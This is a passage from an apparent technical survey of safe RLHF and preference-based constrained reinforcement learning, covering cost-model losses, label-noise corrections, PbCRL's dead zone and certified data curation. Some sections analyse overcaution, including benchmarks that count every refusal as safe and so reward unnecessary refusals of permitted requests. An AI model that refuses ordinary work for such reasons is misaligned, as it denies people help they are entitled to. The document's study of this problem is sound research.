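Like the slow clean drive, the refusal has a low reward and no cost. A single overall preference would mix the refusal's uselessness with the danger of the other response, and a merged good-or-bad label could put both responses in the bad set.

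Most prompts allow a response that is both helpful and harmless. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, refusing is safe but unhelpful. Training a model only to avoid harm would not teach it to prefer a helpful answer over a refusal.

### How raters label a response

The annotation has two stages, which Dai and colleagues took from an earlier data set, *BeaverTails* (2023).

1. A rater checks one response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The response is safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
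2. The rater compares two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Each prompt has three to six responses, and every possible pair goes into the data, so five responses yield ten pairs.

With the checklist, raters are less likely to label a response unsafe just because they dislike it than they would be with a bare question about safety, because a useless refusal matches none of the 14 categories. In *BeaverTails*, a helpfulness model's scores did not correlate significantly with the safety labels. This suggests that raters judged safety separately from helpfulness, although real differences between safe and unsafe responses could hide a bias.

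Crowdworkers had trouble understanding the separate criteria, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples to train them. The researchers tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of their own answers.

### A cost loss with a zero point

The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. If y₁ is the more helpful response and y₀ the less helpful one:

reward loss = −log σ(R(y₁) − R(y₀))

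The cost model combines a comparison with two safety labels. Here y₁ is the more harmful response:

cost loss = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₀)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₀ × C(y₀))

The sign s is +1 if the rater labelled the response harmful and −1 if the rater labelled it harmless. The first term orders the two responses, and the other two determine where zero lies.

Suppose the harmful response has a cost of 2 and the harmless one a cost of −1. The total loss is about 0.5. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, but the harmless response now has a cost of 2, which wrongly classifies it as harmful. The total loss rises to about 2.2.

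Each label term uses the earlier formula for a safety label, σ(b − C), with the limit b set to zero. This gives the Lagrangian method a limit to enforce. Learned costs can have the right order and the right zero point while the worst ones are still too small. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* addresses this problem with a "dead zone".

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less, but Dai and colleagues limit only the average cost, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A response with a cost of −3 is predicted to have about a 95% chance of being safe. But nine responses at −4.5 and one at 10.5 also average −3, so a model can meet the limit even if one response in ten is plainly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises the method for offering no formal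 guarantee that the trained model is likely to satisfy its constraint.

### Separate questions against one overall question

To test the separate questions, Dai and colleagues asked raters for a single overall preference on the responses from the first round. Raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

If every pair had one right answer and raters erred independently, these figures would correspond to error rates of about 26% for the overall preference, 19% for helpfulness and 21% for safety. Some of the extra disagreement on the overall question probably arose because raters weighed helpfulness and safety differently, not because they made mistakes. But even when asked about safety separately, two trained raters disagreed a third of the time.

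The researchers also checked a tenth of the raters' work themselves. Their agreement with the raters was at least 90% for the separate questions and below 80% for the overall one. The first figure is high partly because the researchers accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%.

In GPT-4's evaluations, a language model trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The difference may not come only from the question annotators were asked, since Safe RLHF also had the safety labels and an adjustable multiplier. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later data set, likewise reports better results on both criteria with separate preferences, but it also compares Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF, so the same limitation applies.

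Making the multiplier adjustable seems to help. Safe RLHF also tested seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

The main experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced its share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also preferred the final model's responses to the starting model's, by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

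The improvement can't be attributed to separate labels alone, because from the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and added them to the training data. The project's crowdworkers provided the labels and also judged whether the final responses were safe, so a gap in their training could affect both the labels and the evaluation.

### Alarming words

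Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the original cost model reacts to alarming words regardless of context. In one of their examples, a writer asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this response 0.80, where scores above zero mean unsafe. It gave 0.70 to another response that tells a user not to try to obtain sensitive information from government databases because the method is "dangerous and unethical". A cost model that penalises a refusal for describing the danger will steer the language model away from refusing, which is its safest option.

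Pandit and colleagues replace the cost model with a plain classifier that learns only from safe-or-unsafe labels. They train it on 2,500 responses, including safe ones with alarming words. It outputs the probability that a response is unsafe. Under the labelling rule, any content that could assist malicious use is unsafe, whatever the user's intention.

They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit d:

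maximise R(π) − λ × max(0, C(π) − d)

"Certifiable" refers to a proof that, if λ is large enough, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most a small amount. The proof concerns the average predicted cost, so it does not show that the predictions are right.

The table compares the two cost models. In the first test, both learned from the original Safe RLHF data. The second test used XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words.

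| Test | Original cost model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF data: safe responses recognised | 44 of 466 | 444 of 466 |
| Safe RLHF data: unsafe responses recognised | 534 of 534 | 526 of 534 |
| XSTest: correct on harmless prompts | 18 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| XSTest: correct on harmful prompts | 14 of 200 | 187 of 200 |

The last row is surprising because a cost model that reacts to alarming words should do well on harmful prompts. The most likely explanation is that the language model had refused most of these prompts, and the cost model rated the refusals unsafe too.

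Experts also reviewed the Safe RLHF language model's responses to 1,000 other prompts. The original cost model labelled only 94 responses safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The classifier labelled 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The experts therefore agreed with about 91% of the safe labels from each, but the original cost model rejected at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe.

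Pandit and colleagues then trained language models with each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators judged the models' responses to prompts from the researchers' own collection.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Original | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Classifier | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
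| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Both changes help, and together they help far more than the sum of their separate effects. But the classifier differs from the original in its training data and starting point as well as its loss. It started from Llama 2 7B Chat, a newer model already tuned for conversation, while the original started from plain LLaMA-7B. The table therefore doesn't show how much the language model gained from dropping the comparisons.

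### In defence of the original loss

Pandit and colleagues also claim that the original loss has a structural flaw. When a rater finds one of two safe responses slightly more harmful, the comparison raises that response's cost while its safe label lowers it. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five labels. In their worked example, the comparisons outweigh the labels, and a safe response ends up with a cost of 0.1.

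That count does not match the published loss, which includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so each response has one label term for every comparison it takes part in. For a single pair of safe responses, the loss is lowest when the more harmful one has half the cost of the safer one. If the safer response has a cost of −0.9, as in the example, the other gets −0.45 and still counts as safe.

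Adding more responses doesn't change this if the raters are consistent. For the safe response with the highest cost, each comparison pushes the cost up with a force of at most 0.5, while each label term pushes it down with a force above 0.5 as soon as the cost exceeds zero. However, the comparisons pull the costs of some safe responses closer to zero, where a small prediction error is enough to misclassify them.

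The false alarms are harder to dismiss. The original cost model was right on only 58% of the shared test data, whereas Dai and colleagues report an accuracy of about 86% for a cost model trained on data from all three rounds. The test sets differ, but the gap is large. A misplaced zero point would also make a model recognise every unsafe response and reject nearly all the safe ones, even if it ranked the responses well. Trying other cut-offs would show whether the model failed to understand context or only had the wrong threshold.

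Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's raw score as the cost, but this improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did. They argue that comparisons give the language model a direction to move in. Safety labels alone don't distinguish milder harmful responses from worse ones, so a model that produces only harmful responses may get little guidance on how to improve.

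The classifier's advantage is that its costs are probabilities, so their average is the predicted share of harmful responses. An engineer can interpret a limit on that share directly. A few extremely safe responses also can't offset a dangerous one, as they can when costs are unbounded.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Both cost models treat every label as correct. If an engineer knows the flip rate e, one repair is to pass the model's prediction P through the earlier flip formula, (1 − 2e) × P + e, before comparing it with the label. The model can then be certain about a response and still expect some contrary labels. Another repair changes the loss:

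corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the given label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a response is unsafe, the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, and 10% of labels are wrong. The usual loss is 0.11 for an "unsafe" label and 2.30 for a "safe" one. The corrected losses are −0.17 and 2.58. Since nine labels in ten are "unsafe", the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.17) + 0.1 × 2.58, or about 0.11, the same as the usual loss with no label errors.

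The correction works on average, but it makes individual losses more extreme, and the effect grows as e approaches one half. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested two fixed-rate adjustments on reward models with randomly flipped preferences. With 20% flipped, the adjustments raised average accuracy from 67.8% to about 70%. With 40% flipped, the adjusted models scored 62.3% and 61.9%, slightly below the unadjusted model's 62.8%.

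The researchers' own method filters the preferences instead. Two reward models train side by side, each on the pairs that have the lowest loss under the other. The method reached 74.2% with 20% of the preferences flipped and 68.2% with 40% flipped. Filtering is risky for safety work because a pair that shows a rare hazard can also have a high loss, and the filter may discard it as a mistake.

### A flip rate for each comparison

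Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary between comparisons. Their method, FA-DPO, trains the language model directly on preferences, much as PreSa trains a policy. For each pair, the loss is:

−log[(1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P)]

P is the predicted probability that an error-free rater would give the recorded answer, and ε is the flip probability for that pair. When ε is 0.5, the answer has no effect on the language model. Above 0.5, training favours the response the rater rejected. A small second model estimates ε from features such as the lengths of the two responses, and training alternates between the two models.

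The experiments simulated preference flips that depended on features of each pair. With 40% of the preferences in the UltraFeedback data set flipped, a one-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for training without correction and 54.1% for the best alternative. With only 10% flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy was lower, at 67.2%. The simulation flipped every pair whose features gave it a high enough score, and such a regular pattern is probably easier to learn when it affects more pairs.

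In its main experiments, FA-DPO corrected overall preferences, which merge harm with other considerations, rather than separate judgements of harm. The experiments did not use *PKU-SafeRLHF*.

The features also stay the same when the two responses are swapped. FA-DPO can therefore represent raters who make more mistakes on long responses, but not raters who favour the longer response, because those raters err only when the shorter one is better. A rater who excuses a scrape because the car was fast also errs in only one direction.

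### CleanRM: estimating the errors from a few clean labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give every response two error rates. In terms of safety, m is the probability that a rater misses real harm and f is the probability of a false alarm. The corrected losses are:

"unsafe" label: [(1 − f) × L_unsafe − m × L_safe] / (1 − m − f)

"safe" label: [(1 − m) × L_safe − f × L_unsafe] / (1 − m − f)

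L_unsafe and L_safe are the ordinary losses for the two labels, and m + f must be below 1.

This correction could handle the earlier raters who call the slow clean drive unsafe 60% of the time. With f at 0.6 and m at 0 for that drive, the loss for an "unsafe" label stays at L_unsafe, while the loss for a "safe" label becomes 2.5 × L_safe − 1.5 × L_unsafe. Averaged over 60% "unsafe" and 40% "safe" labels, the L_unsafe terms cancel, leaving L_safe. The cost model would therefore learn that the drive is safe even though most of the drive's labels are wrong.

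The difficulty is finding m and f, which noisy labels alone can't reveal. CleanRM uses a small set of clean labels. A network guesses the two rates for each response, and the software uses them to estimate the true label:

estimated label = (observed label − f) / (1 − m − f)

An observed label is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". The software compares the responses and their estimated labels with the clean set using optimal transport, which matches two collections of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two responses is small if they are similar and their labels agree. Training adjusts the guessed error rates to minimize this total. If raters often called a kind of response unsafe but similar responses in the clean set are mostly safe, the network should learn a high false-alarm rate for that kind.

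Each response in the *PKU-SafeRLHF* data has a harm severity grade from 0 to 3. Pan and colleagues converted the grades into two classes, so here CleanRM corrects safety labels on single responses. In their other tests, it corrects helpfulness ratings and overall scores. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with probabilities that depended on a separate model's score for each response.

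The table shows R² on clean test labels. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | R² on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 |

Most of the gain disappeared when every response had the same flip rate. Five competing methods had lower average absolute error than CleanRM. In another test, with flip rates from 5% to 20%, CleanRM's R² stayed above 0.80 even when only 1% of the training labels were clean.

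Pan and colleagues also trained two language models with the learned scores as the reward. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts, the safety score of Qwen3-8B was 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 without correction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.696 and 0.522. But another language model judged the responses, and it was instructed to count every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 1. The safety benchmarks also did not measure helpfulness, so some of the gains may come from unnecessary refusals.

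An engineer could apply CleanRM's correction to the two label terms in Safe RLHF's cost loss. The comparison term would need a separate correction, since Pan and colleagues leave pairwise comparisons to future work.

Pan and colleagues suggest getting the clean labels from expert checks or repeated annotation. Repeated annotation removes careless mistakes but not a bias that most raters share, such as a dislike of slow driving. Experts can correct that bias only if they judge danger by a stricter standard than the raters did.

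## PbCRL: when ranking costs correctly still underestimates risk

Safe RLHF's cost loss determines the order and sign of the learned costs but not their size, which matters when the limit applies to an average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Chenglin Li, Grant Ruan and Hua Geng, ICML 2026) addresses this problem with a method called Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL). Raters say which of two runs is safer and whether each run is safe. The reward function is known, but the cost function and limit are not.

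### Same answers, different averages

The table shows two invented sets of five drives with a true cost limit of 20.

| Drive | True cost, set A | True cost, set B | Learned cost | Learned cost with unsafe drives raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 25 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 95 | 23 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 30 | 15 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

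The drives have the same order in both sets, and only drives 4 and 5 exceed the limit, so an error-free rater gives identical answers about the two sets. The learned costs in the fourth column agree with all these answers, and their average is below the learned limit of zero, which puts both sets within the limit. This is correct for set B but wrong for set A, whose true average is 10 over the limit.

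Set A has a heavy tail: a few runs have far higher costs than the rest and pull up the average. The researchers expect this pattern in safety problems because one failure makes others more likely. For example, a robot that has just hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another. They argue that Bradley-Terry models tend to learn a roughly symmetric distribution of costs, and so underestimate the average.

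The PbCRL paper supports the claim about symmetry with experiments, not a proof. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that how much comparisons reveal about the size of costs depends on how raters err. Unlimited comparisons reveal the gaps between costs if raters make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, but only the order if raters never make mistakes. In PbCRL's robot experiments, a script answers the comparisons using the true cost. Once a model has every order and sign right, doubling all its costs always lowers the loss, so their size depends on the network and on when training stops.

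Asking raters to choose between gambles could supply the cost sizes that rankings leave out. Skalse and colleagues note that such preferences determine a run's value up to a choice of unit and zero point. For example, a rater might choose between a driver who scrapes a barrier on every trip and one who crashes on one trip in ten.

Engineers could also limit the share of runs that exceed the threshold, as TraCeS does. Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a known cost function. But sets A and B would then count as equally dangerous, because each has two drives over the threshold.

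### The dead zone

PbCRL keeps the average and changes one term of the loss. If C is a run's learned total cost, the two safety terms are:

safe run: loss = −log σ(−C)

unsafe run: loss = −log σ(C − δ)

The number δ, usually 1, is the upper end of PbCRL's dead zone. An unsafe run with a learned cost of 0.5 is already on the correct side of zero, and its loss without the dead zone is 0.47. With δ at 1, the loss is 0.97, and the gradient pushing the cost upwards has a magnitude of 0.62 instead of 0.38.

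The PbCRL paper proves that, from the same starting point and after the same number of training steps, every unsafe run has a higher cost with the dead zone than without it, and concludes that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail. The proof treats each run's cost as a separate number and leaves out the comparisons.

The paper's equations also imply that the dead zone can raise an unsafe run's cost by at most δ, a limit the paper does not mention. This is because the new loss, measured from δ instead of from zero, is the old one with a lower starting point. Matching the true costs of set A would require moving drive 5 far beyond drive 4, which the dead zone can't do. The theorem shows that more runs lie above any given positive cost, which is a weaker property than a heavy tail.

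Raising the average may still be enough to judge a policy correctly. In the last column of the table, adding 2 to the cost of each unsafe drive raises the average above zero. PbCRL would then correctly reject a policy that produces set A, but it would also reject one that produces set B. The labels don't show which value of δ is right.

### A bonus for spread

Another term rewards the cost model for giving different runs different costs:

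signal-to-noise loss = −ζ × (variance of the learned costs) / (entropy of the preference labels)

Here ζ is a small weight, and entropy measures how evenly the labels divide between "first run safer" and "second run safer".

The idea comes from work on language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

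Razin and colleagues rescale the rewards before comparing variances, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without better separating good responses from bad ones. PbCRL's term has no such correction. As the costs grow, the bonus grows with their square, while the penalties for wrong answers grow only in proportion. A large enough ζ could therefore favour inflating the costs without limit. The entropy does little to prevent this. If the software shows the two runs in random order, each of the two possible answers is correct about half the time, and the entropy stays near its maximum of 0.69 however unreliable the raters are.

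In tests on the Goal navigation task, ζ had to be small. The cost limit was 20.

| ζ | Return, halfway | Cost, halfway | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1 | 24.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 |
| 0.00001 | 22.5 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.001 (usual setting) | 22.9 | 18.4 | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 21.9 |

At its usual setting, the term brought the cost within the limit sooner and raised the final return by 13%. It made almost no difference to the final cost, so PbCRL's safety at the end of training must come from something else.

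### Most labels first, a few later

In the robot and driving experiments, PbCRL uses 18,000 queries to train the cost model before the policy starts learning, and 2,000 more while it learns. In the Car Racing study of justified preferences, a query took 7.9 seconds. At that speed, 20,000 queries would take about 44 hours. The Car Racing clips also lasted only 20 steps, compared with 1,000 for a navigation run in the PbCRL experiments.

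The first 18,000 queries are about runs by an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which is also the method used as the oracle. Many of these runs are probably close to the true limit, and an engineer who doesn't know the cost would struggle to collect a similar set.

During the second stage, PbCRL also adjusts δ. It compares the share of new runs to which the model gives a cost above zero with the share that raters call unsafe, and tries to minimise:

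(predicted violation rate − labelled violation rate)²

If raters report 15 violations in 100 runs, δ should rise when the model predicts 10 and fall when it predicts 20. The researchers describe this update as gradient descent, but the formula has no useful slope in δ, because a count changes in jumps and δ affects it only after the model has trained again. In practice, the software needs an approximation or a simple rule for raising and lowering δ.

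Matching these rates does not make the average costs match. In the example of five drives, the original learned costs already predict the correct number of violations, two in five, so the rule would not change δ even for set A.

The second stage seems to help. Without it, the final cost was 22.7 instead of 18.5 on Goal, and 37.5 instead of 34.9 on Push, where the limit was 35. Returns were slightly higher without it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of adjusting δ from that of the 2,000 labels on the policy's own behaviour.

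### Six robot tasks

The researchers compared PbCRL with RLSF, the PPO-Lagrangian oracle, and a version of Safe RLHF adapted for robots, called "plain Bradley-Terry" here. The table gives the average return and true cost over five training runs, with the cost limit in brackets. The first three tasks have speed limits. In Button, a harder navigation task than Goal and Push, the robot must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles as well as fixed ones.

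| Task | Oracle | PbCRL | RLSF | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,084 / 3.26 | 2,494 / 5.58 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,415 / 3.66 | 2,807 / 4.91 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 4,816 / 4.05 | 5,948 / 5.89 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
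| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks, while plain Bradley-Terry exceeded it on five. On Goal, PbCRL reduced the cost by 31% and lost less than 4% of the return. On Push, it reduced the cost by less and lost 22% of the return. The two methods differed little in safety on the speed tasks, and on Walker2d plain Bradley-Terry stayed within the limit and had a higher return.

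Plain Bradley-Terry's failures on the navigation tasks fit the argument about averages. Its final policies had average learned costs of 0.1 on Goal and −0.5 on Button, so by the cost model's estimates the Goal policy was almost exactly at the limit and the Button policy was within it. The model also classified runs about as accurately as PbCRL's did, at 85% against 87% on Goal and 82% against 80% on Button. Yet the policy trained on Button exceeded the limit by 27%, which could not have been predicted from accuracy alone.

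RLSF's returns are low because it tends to overestimate cost. On Goal, its learned cost was 89.5, when the true cost was 8.2 and the limit was 20. Chirra and colleagues had labelled every step on such tasks to avoid this problem. The comparison therefore shows that PbCRL works better than RLSF with labels for whole runs, but it doesn't show that RLSF fails when every step is labelled.

### Does the shape of the costs explain the result?

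The researchers use the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how well the learned costs match the true ones. For two samples of equal size, it is the root mean square of the gaps between costs of the same rank in the two samples. A distance of zero means the distributions are identical.

| Task | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Push | 20.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
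| Button | 44.3 | 78.8 | 165.5 |

The researchers also plotted the estimated and true costs of 5,000 runs on Goal. The true costs had a long right tail and an average above the limit. The plain Bradley-Terry estimates were distributed fairly symmetrically, with an average below the limit. The PbCRL estimates had a tail and an average much closer to those of the true costs.

The driving experiments weaken this explanation. PbCRL kept its cost below the limit of 0.1 on both a blocked-road task (0.07, with a return of 36.4) and a lane-change task (0.08), while plain Bradley-Terry exceeded 0.1 on both. But on the blocked road, the two methods were almost equally far from the true cost distribution, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for plain Bradley-Terry. A better match in shape can't be the whole reason for the safer driving there, and a general push towards caution might be enough to explain it.

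A preliminary test on language models used real human feedback from the Safe RLHF data set. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare its responses with those of the starting model. PbCRL won 80.7% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 82.1% on harmlessness, against 79.4% and 76.5% for Safe RLHF. A model trained only for helpfulness won 60.7% on harmlessness, so the two goals conflicted less here than speed and safety do for a robot. The average learned costs of PbCRL and Safe RLHF were almost equal, at −3.03 and −2.97.

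### A larger δ or a stricter limit

Varying δ during the first stage of training had a steady effect on behaviour.

| δ | Goal return | Goal cost | Goal distance | Push return | Push cost | Push distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 38.9 | 4.2 | 42.5 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 3.8 | 40.3 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 34.9 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 29.1 | 3.0 | 30.9 | 23.6 |

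The distance is smallest when δ is 1, but the cost keeps falling beyond 1. The researchers could see that 1 was a good choice because they knew the true costs. Someone with only labels would have to rely on the adjustment during the second stage.

A simpler remedy would be to give plain Bradley-Terry a stricter limit. The researchers tried limits of 18, 15 and 10 on Goal and report that this lowered the cost but balanced safety and reward less well than PbCRL did. They add that this may be unworkable in practice, because the true limit is only implicit in the raters' labels. But an engineer can tighten the limit on the learned cost without knowing the true one, as Dai and colleagues did when they required an average of −3 instead of 0.

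The dead zone has one advantage over a fixed margin, which is that it does not tighten the limit for a policy that is always safe. Suppose it raises the cost of every unsafe run by the full δ, and a share v of a policy's runs are unsafe. The policy then meets the limit only if its average cost without the dead zone is at most −v × δ. This margin of v × δ shrinks as violations become rarer and disappears when there are none.

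### When raters disagree

PbCRL assumes error-free feedback, but an appendix to the paper tests it with noisy preference labels. The appendix reports only the distance between distributions, not how the trained policies behave. On Goal, 10% noise raised PbCRL's distance from 16.8 to 36.8, still below plain Bradley-Terry's 42.7 without noise. At 30% noise, PbCRL's distance was 82.8 and plain Bradley-Terry's was 79.6. On the blocked road, the two methods' distances were close to each other at every noise level.

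What disputed safety labels would do follows from the loss. This is a calculation, not a finding of the paper, and it leaves out the comparisons and the bonus for spread. Take a group of runs that the cost model can't tell apart, and let q be the share of their labels that say "unsafe". The average loss is:

(1 − q) × [−log σ(−C)] + q × [−log σ(C − δ)]

It is lowest where the downward push from "safe" labels balances the upward push from "unsafe" ones:

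(1 − q) × σ(C) = q × σ(δ − C)

Setting C to zero gives the share at which the fitted cost changes sign:

q = 1 / (1 + 2 × σ(δ))

Without a dead zone, this is 50%. With δ at 1 it is about 41%, and with δ at 2 about 36%. Since σ(δ) is always below 1, no dead zone can bring it below one third.

| Share of labels that say "unsafe" | Cost, δ = 0 | Cost, δ = 1 | Cost, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.13 | −2.10 |
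| 40% | −0.41 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.03 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.13 | 4.10 |

This is only modestly cautious. A cut-off of 41% treats a missed danger as about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the ratio can't exceed 2 however large δ is. An engineer who considers a missed crash ten times as bad as a false alarm would want a cut-off of about 9%, which no δ can produce. Giving "unsafe" labels ten times the weight would achieve it.

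The lower cut-off helps when some raters see a real danger that others miss. If 60% of raters overlook a scrape, plain Bradley-Terry gives the drive a negative cost, while a δ of 2 makes the cost positive. But the calculation is the same when raters disagree because some of them dislike slow driving. If 45% call a slow, clean drive unsafe, plain Bradley-Terry follows the majority and correctly gives it a negative cost, while a δ of 1 makes the cost positive and the model counts the drive as a violation.

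That matters little when a fast clean drive is possible, because the agent would prefer it anyway. On the icy road from earlier, where every fast drive ends in a scrape, the learned limit now forbids a policy that always chooses the slow clean drive. The multiplier would keep rising, and the agent might learn not to drive at all if raters consider standing still safer.

If raters have the stronger bias from earlier, calling the slow clean drive unsafe 60% of the time and the fast scraped one 40% of the time, the slow drive wrongly gets the higher cost. The dead zone widens the gap from 0.81 without it to 1.07 at δ = 1 and 1.46 at δ = 2. A larger δ eventually marks both drives as unsafe, but the scraped drive still gets the lower cost.

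Even random label flips could disrupt the adjustment of δ. In the earlier example, 5% of runs are unsafe and raters get 10% of labels wrong, so they label 14% of runs unsafe. An ideal cost model still predicts the true 5%, which the rule treats as an underestimate, so δ rises. But only 10% of the labels on safe runs are "unsafe", and no value of δ can give those runs a positive cost. The predicted rate stays at 5% and δ keeps growing, which makes the policy more and more cautious about its remaining violations. Comparing the predictions with a small sample of carefully rechecked runs would avoid this.

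## How many safety labels are needed: certificates and sample bounds

PbCRL used 20,000 queries per task, and 1,000 labelled runs were sometimes enough for TraCeS, but the researchers chose those budgets and then checked the results against the true cost. An engineer without the true cost needs another way to know when there are enough labels. One option is to audit the training data with held-out labels. Another is to prove in advance how the number of labels needed grows as the permitted error shrinks.

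### Ranking by preference, auditing by label

*Certified Safety Curation*, a paper from September 2026, takes the first approach for offline learning. Its method selects the runs in a fixed collection that look safe, audits the selection with a small labelled sample, and trains a policy to copy the selected runs.

The ranking uses only preferences. For 1,000 pairs of 30-step segments, a script standing in for a rater labels the safer segment. A network, which receives neither the actions nor the reward as input, then learns a safety value for each state using the Bradley-Terry model. A run's score is the average value of its states. Averaging matters because the comparisons constrain only totals, so the value of any single state is unreliable. When the researchers instead used values to weight individual steps, the trained policies exceeded the limit on seven of nine tasks, even when the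 value was the true cost of each step.

A ranking can't show where the safe runs end. To find out, the software draws 200 runs at random from the collection, and someone labels each one as within the cost limit or over it. The engineer has already chosen α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe runs in the selection, and δ, the acceptable risk of a false certificate. The researchers used 25% and 10%. The audit works as follows:

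1. Take the 15% of runs with the highest scores. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs will be among them.
2. Count the unsafe runs among those 30.
3. Calculate the chance of a count this low if slightly more than 25% of the selection were unsafe.
4. If that chance is 10% or less, certify the selection and test the top 20%, then the top 25%, and so on up to 70%. Stop at the first failure and keep the last selection that passed.

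With 30 labels, a selection passes if four runs are unsafe, because the chance in step 3 is 9.8%, but fails if five are, because the chance rises to 20%. (These figures treat the selection as very large, while the paper uses an exact formula for finite collections.) So the method can certify a limit of 25% only if no more than 13% of the labelled runs are unsafe. A selection in which 15% of runs are truly unsafe passes only about half the time. If the first test fails, the method certifies nothing and trains on a cautiously small selection instead.

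### What the certificate promises

The guarantee is:

P(the method issues a certificate and more than α of the selected runs are unsafe) ≤ δ

The proof requires the software to fix the ranking and the list of thresholds before it draws the 200 runs at random, but the ranking doesn't have to be good. Flipped preferences therefore make the selection worse without invalidating the certificate. With 30% of preferences flipped, the share of selected runs that were truly safe fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on Swimmer, but the rate of false certificates never rose above 10%.

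The same reasoning applies when preferences follow the reward. If raters prefer the fast scraped drive to the slow clean one, scraped drives will rise to the top of the ranking, and correct calibration labels will identify them as unsafe. But the audit won't detect that slow clean drives are missing, because it counts only the unsafe runs in the selection.

The guarantee limits how often the method issues a false certificate, but it doesn't limit the fraction of issued certificates that are false. The researchers measured both rates by redrawing the 200 labelled runs 2,000 times for each of three trained rankings.

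| Task | Lowest unsafe share of any tested selection | Draws that led to a certificate | Certificates that were false | Labels for a 50% chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 12% | 65% | 7% | 140 |
| Walker2d | 14% | 49% | 0% | 203 |
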